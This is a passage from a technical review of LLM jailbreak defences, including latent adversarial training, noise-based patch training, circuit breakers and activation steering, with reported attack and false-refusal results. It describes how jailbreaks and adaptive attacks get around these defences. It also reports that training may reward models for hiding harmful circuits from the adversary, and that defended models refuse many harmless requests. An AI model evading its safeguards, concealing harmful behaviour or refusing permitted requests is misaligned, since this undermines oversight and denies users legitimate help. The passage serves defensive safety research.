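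$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 < 6} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $L$ is low when the model is likely to give the reply in question. One training step goes like this:

1. Run the model on the request and compute its activations at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24.
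2. Search for a perturbation by adjusting $\delta$ along the gradient 16 times, so that the harmful reply becomes more likely and the harmless one less likely. Whenever $\delta$ grows longer than the limit, shrink it back.
3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights so that the model gives the harmless reply despite the perturbation. The recipe makes four such updates per search, and changes only a small set of added weights.

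Suppose the loss is 0.5 for the harmless reply and 6 for the harmful one, so the objective is −5.5. The search finds a perturbation that changes the losses to 4 and 1, which raises the objective to 3. The weight updates then bring it down to, say, −1, and the next search looks for a perturbation that works against the new weights. (These numbers are invented.)

This search takes much less compute than a search for text. It needs 16 gradient steps, while GCG has to test many thousands of candidate prompts.

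The formula only covers harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would do well on it. To prevent this, developers have to add ordinary training on harmless requests. The perturbation also changes activations only at existing token positions. A jailbreak usually adds tokens to the prompt, and later layers can attend to those tokens directly, so a model that withstood every perturbation within the limit could still fail when an attacker adds a suffix.

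### How much freedom should the adversary have?

An adversary that can change any activation by any amount can always make the model fail. For example, if developers train a model never to write the word "kill", the adversary can push the final layer towards that word. The post therefore suggests barring the adversary from the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting how much it can change each one.

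A commenter objected to limiting how much each individual value can change. If the model recorded the presence of the RSA-2048 factors as one very large number, a small change to that number wouldn't trigger the bad behaviour. The adversary would have to find many small changes in earlier layers that add up to the large one, which might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones. The limit on the length of $\delta$ in the recipe above does this. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a perturbation of length 6 could change one entry by 6 or every entry by about 0.09.

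Another commenter worried that the training would reward models for hiding harmful behaviour from the adversary. The weights could change so that the circuit for bad behaviour is still there but the search no longer finds it. Someone who replied agreed that training would favour internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that actual robustness would be easier to learn than concealment. The post has no experiments that test either possibility. By the post's own account, the method also can't repair a model that is already robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start.

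### Training against random noise

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, attacked models without any search. They drew a vector $\delta$ of random numbers, rescaled it so that its entries had the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as those of the activation $h$, and added it at one layer before each new token of the reply:

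$$h \leftarrow h + \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h).$$

The experiment added noise at every layer of 12 open models, using 100 requests from AdvBench. At the most vulnerable layer, noise made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give harmful replies to 41% of the requests and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to 45%. The rates rise to 96% and 89% if the attack only has to work at one layer, whichever it is, but that gives it about 30 attempts per request. A language model judged the replies, and in a separate check it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

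The perturbations that Gu and colleagues describe as small are exactly as long as the activations, because the squared length of a vector with $d$ entries is $d(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$ and the noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the activation. It is striking that the models still wrote relevant harmful answers under so much noise, but this isn't evidence that a slight disturbance is enough to produce such answers.

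Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks on eight models in a benchmark called ASABench. They used 60% of them for a defence, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), and the rest for testing. LAPT adds the same kind of noise at a vulnerable layer and trains the model to give its original, safe reply anyway. This takes only 20 training steps. The final weights are a mixture,

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}},$$

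where $\lambda$ is the largest value up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, within five percentage points of the original. The table shows the results for the three instruction-tuned models. Attack success is the average over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | $\lambda$ | Attack success, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | CommonsenseQA, before and after |
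|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57%, 22% | 76%, 75% | 72%, 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29%, 9% | 91%, 87% | 84%, 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35%, 28% | 82%, 79% | 78%, 78% |

Attack success also fell on three base models, by 14 to 21 percentage points. The small losses on CommonsenseQA are expected, because Gu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to keep them small. GSM8K is the fairer test of general ability. Five of the six models lost one to five points on it, and the sixth gained nine.

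For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mixture contains only 10% of the trained weights, and its seven-point improvement could be due to chance, because when Gu and colleagues attacked the original model with three random seeds, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer ranged from 42% to 65%.

Random noise is also much easier to withstand than a perturbation found by search. In $d$ dimensions, a random vector of length $r$ typically moves an activation only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ along any given direction. With 4,096 dimensions, noise of length 64 moves it about 1 unit towards a decision boundary, while an adversary who knows the direction can do the same with a perturbation of length 1. Gu and colleagues built a stronger attack from the gradient of a harmful opening, which raised success at the most vulnerable layer to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 74% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. However, they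 trained LAPT on random noise and report its results only against random noise.

Gu and colleagues also tested the LAPT models on the remaining AdvBench requests and on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. On HEx-PHI, harmful replies from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 62.8% to 15.7%. On AdvBench, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 45.5% to 44.5%. They don't specify whether they added noise, but they probably did, since they describe the rate of harmful replies from such models without an attack as extremely low. Either way, the requests contained no adversarial text. They ran GCG on the original models but don't report running it on the LAPT models, so it's unknown whether LAPT protects against adversarial prompts.

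### Testing defences with adversarial prompts

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison, testing LAT, circuit breakers and its own new defence against six kinds of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, long role-play templates and prompts that another language model had revised repeatedly.

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, also called Representation Rerouting, in 2024. The method trains a model so that its activations become meaningless when it starts to produce harmful text. It works on the states that harmful text itself produces, so it doesn't have to search for perturbations.

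Chen and colleagues' defence leaves the model's weights alone and steers its activations while it runs. Adding the refusal direction to every activation would also block harmless requests, so they trained a small network $f$ that assigns a number to any activation and gives higher numbers to activations that lead to refusal. During use, the defence moves the activation uphill in 20 small steps,

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \nabla f(h),$$

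where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient depends on $h$, so the correction can be strong for a jailbreak and close to zero for an ordinary question.

Chen and colleagues train the network on simulated jailbroken activations instead of collecting real jailbreaks. They start from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses. An inner search then looks for directions that change later layers strongly and consistently, and that lead to activations where the gradient of $f$ is small, because the defence would barely correct these. An outer step updates $f$ to have a large gradient at those activations, while a heavily weighted penalty keeps the gradient small for harmless requests.

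Many of the simulated states aren't jailbreaks. In an early test with 512 directions, an average of 148 per request led Llama-3-8B to give a harmful answer, compared with 267 for Mistral-7B.

The table gives the results for prompts. The harm score measures how specific and harmful the replies are on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the six kinds of attack. False refusals are the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in OR-Bench that the model refuses.

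| Model | Defence | Harm score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 14.9 | 7.4% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 49.0% |
| | LAT | 5.1 | 38.4% |
| | Chen and colleagues' steering | 4.0 | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 59.7 | 1.7% |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 83.3% |
| | LAT | 6.7 | 32.3% |
| | Chen and colleagues' steering | 5.3 | 20.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 33.3 | 4.6% |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.7 | 35.5% |
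| | LAT | 5.8 | 28.3% |
| | Chen and colleagues' steering | 4.5 | 23.3% |

LAT lowered the harm score by about two thirds on Llama and by more than 80% on the other two models. For GCG suffixes alone, the score on Mistral fell from 63.3 to 9.4. Training against internal perturbations can therefore protect a model from existing adversarial prompts, even though it uses states that no prompt produces exactly. This is possibly because the search for a perturbation finds the directions along which refusal is weakest, and jailbreaks push activations in those directions too. That would fit Ball and colleagues' finding that the activation changes from different jailbreaks have a common component.

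The protection seems to depend on which states the training covers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises LAT for perturbations that produce too narrow a range of harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested a similar idea on Llama-3-8B by replacing their inner search with one that aimed only at a fixed affirmative opening. They measured how much of each simulated activation lay in the ten directions along which real jailbreak activations vary most. With the fixed opening, this coverage improved for a few kinds of jailbreak and then levelled off, and the model had weaker protection. Removing the adversarial part of the search also led to low coverage and weak protection. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney worked on both papers, so a test by another group would make this explanation more convincing.

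### Refusing harmless requests

The defences may lower harm scores partly by making models refuse anything suspicious, since a model that refused every request would score zero. With circuit breakers, Mistral refused 83.3% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. LAT raised false refusals from less than 8% without a defence to between 28% and 38%.

Chen and colleagues' own defence has the fewest false refusals in the table, but the comparison favours it. They used 500 OR-Bench samples to train it and then measured false refusals on OR-Bench. They also chose 20 steering steps after trying between 2 and 64 on the two benchmarks in the table. More steps lowered the harm score and raised false refusals, so each model's result is one point on a trade-off. A fair comparison would adjust every defence until the harm scores were equal and then compare false refusals. Even with these advantages, their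 defence at least doubled the rate of false refusals on all three models.

Standard ability tests largely miss the rise in false refusals. LAT lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.5 to 4.9 percentage points but raised false refusals by 24 to 31 points. Gu and colleagues measured LAPT's effect on general ability but not on false refusals, its most likely side effect. However, OR-Bench deliberately collects borderline requests, so a model that refuses a third of them may refuse a far smaller share of requests in ordinary use.

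### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can do well against the attacks it is tested on and still fail against others. Chen and colleagues showed this with AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method that learns from examples of jailbreaks. When they trained it on Mistral with only GCG suffixes, the harm score was 8.8 for GCG and averaged 32.3 for the other five kinds of attack. When they trained it on all six, no score was above 8.3.

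Chen and colleagues train their own defence on simulated states, so all six kinds of jailbreak in the test were new to it. This is a better test, but the jailbreaks were still existing methods. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind, could run the search on the steered model and keep only prompts that work despite the correction. Chen and colleagues also expect trouble with requests in ciphers or encodings such as base64, which may produce activations that their simulated directions hardly cover.

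The other evidence on circuit breakers is mixed. Che and colleagues tested a model with Representation Rerouting, which held up well against their text attacks but not against tampering. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested an attack guided by activations on models including two with circuit breakers, and claims success against state-of-the-art defences.

LAT leaves a similar gap between resistance to text attacks and resistance to internal attacks. The latent-adversarially trained Llama-3-8B that Mishra and colleagues tested resisted their one-word text attack but not steering, even though its training used internal perturbations and no adversarial text. This may be because the training limited the size of the perturbations, and a steering vector can exceed that limit. Stronger text attacks may still succeed, as multi-turn conversations did against the safety-tuned models that Che and colleagues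 tested.
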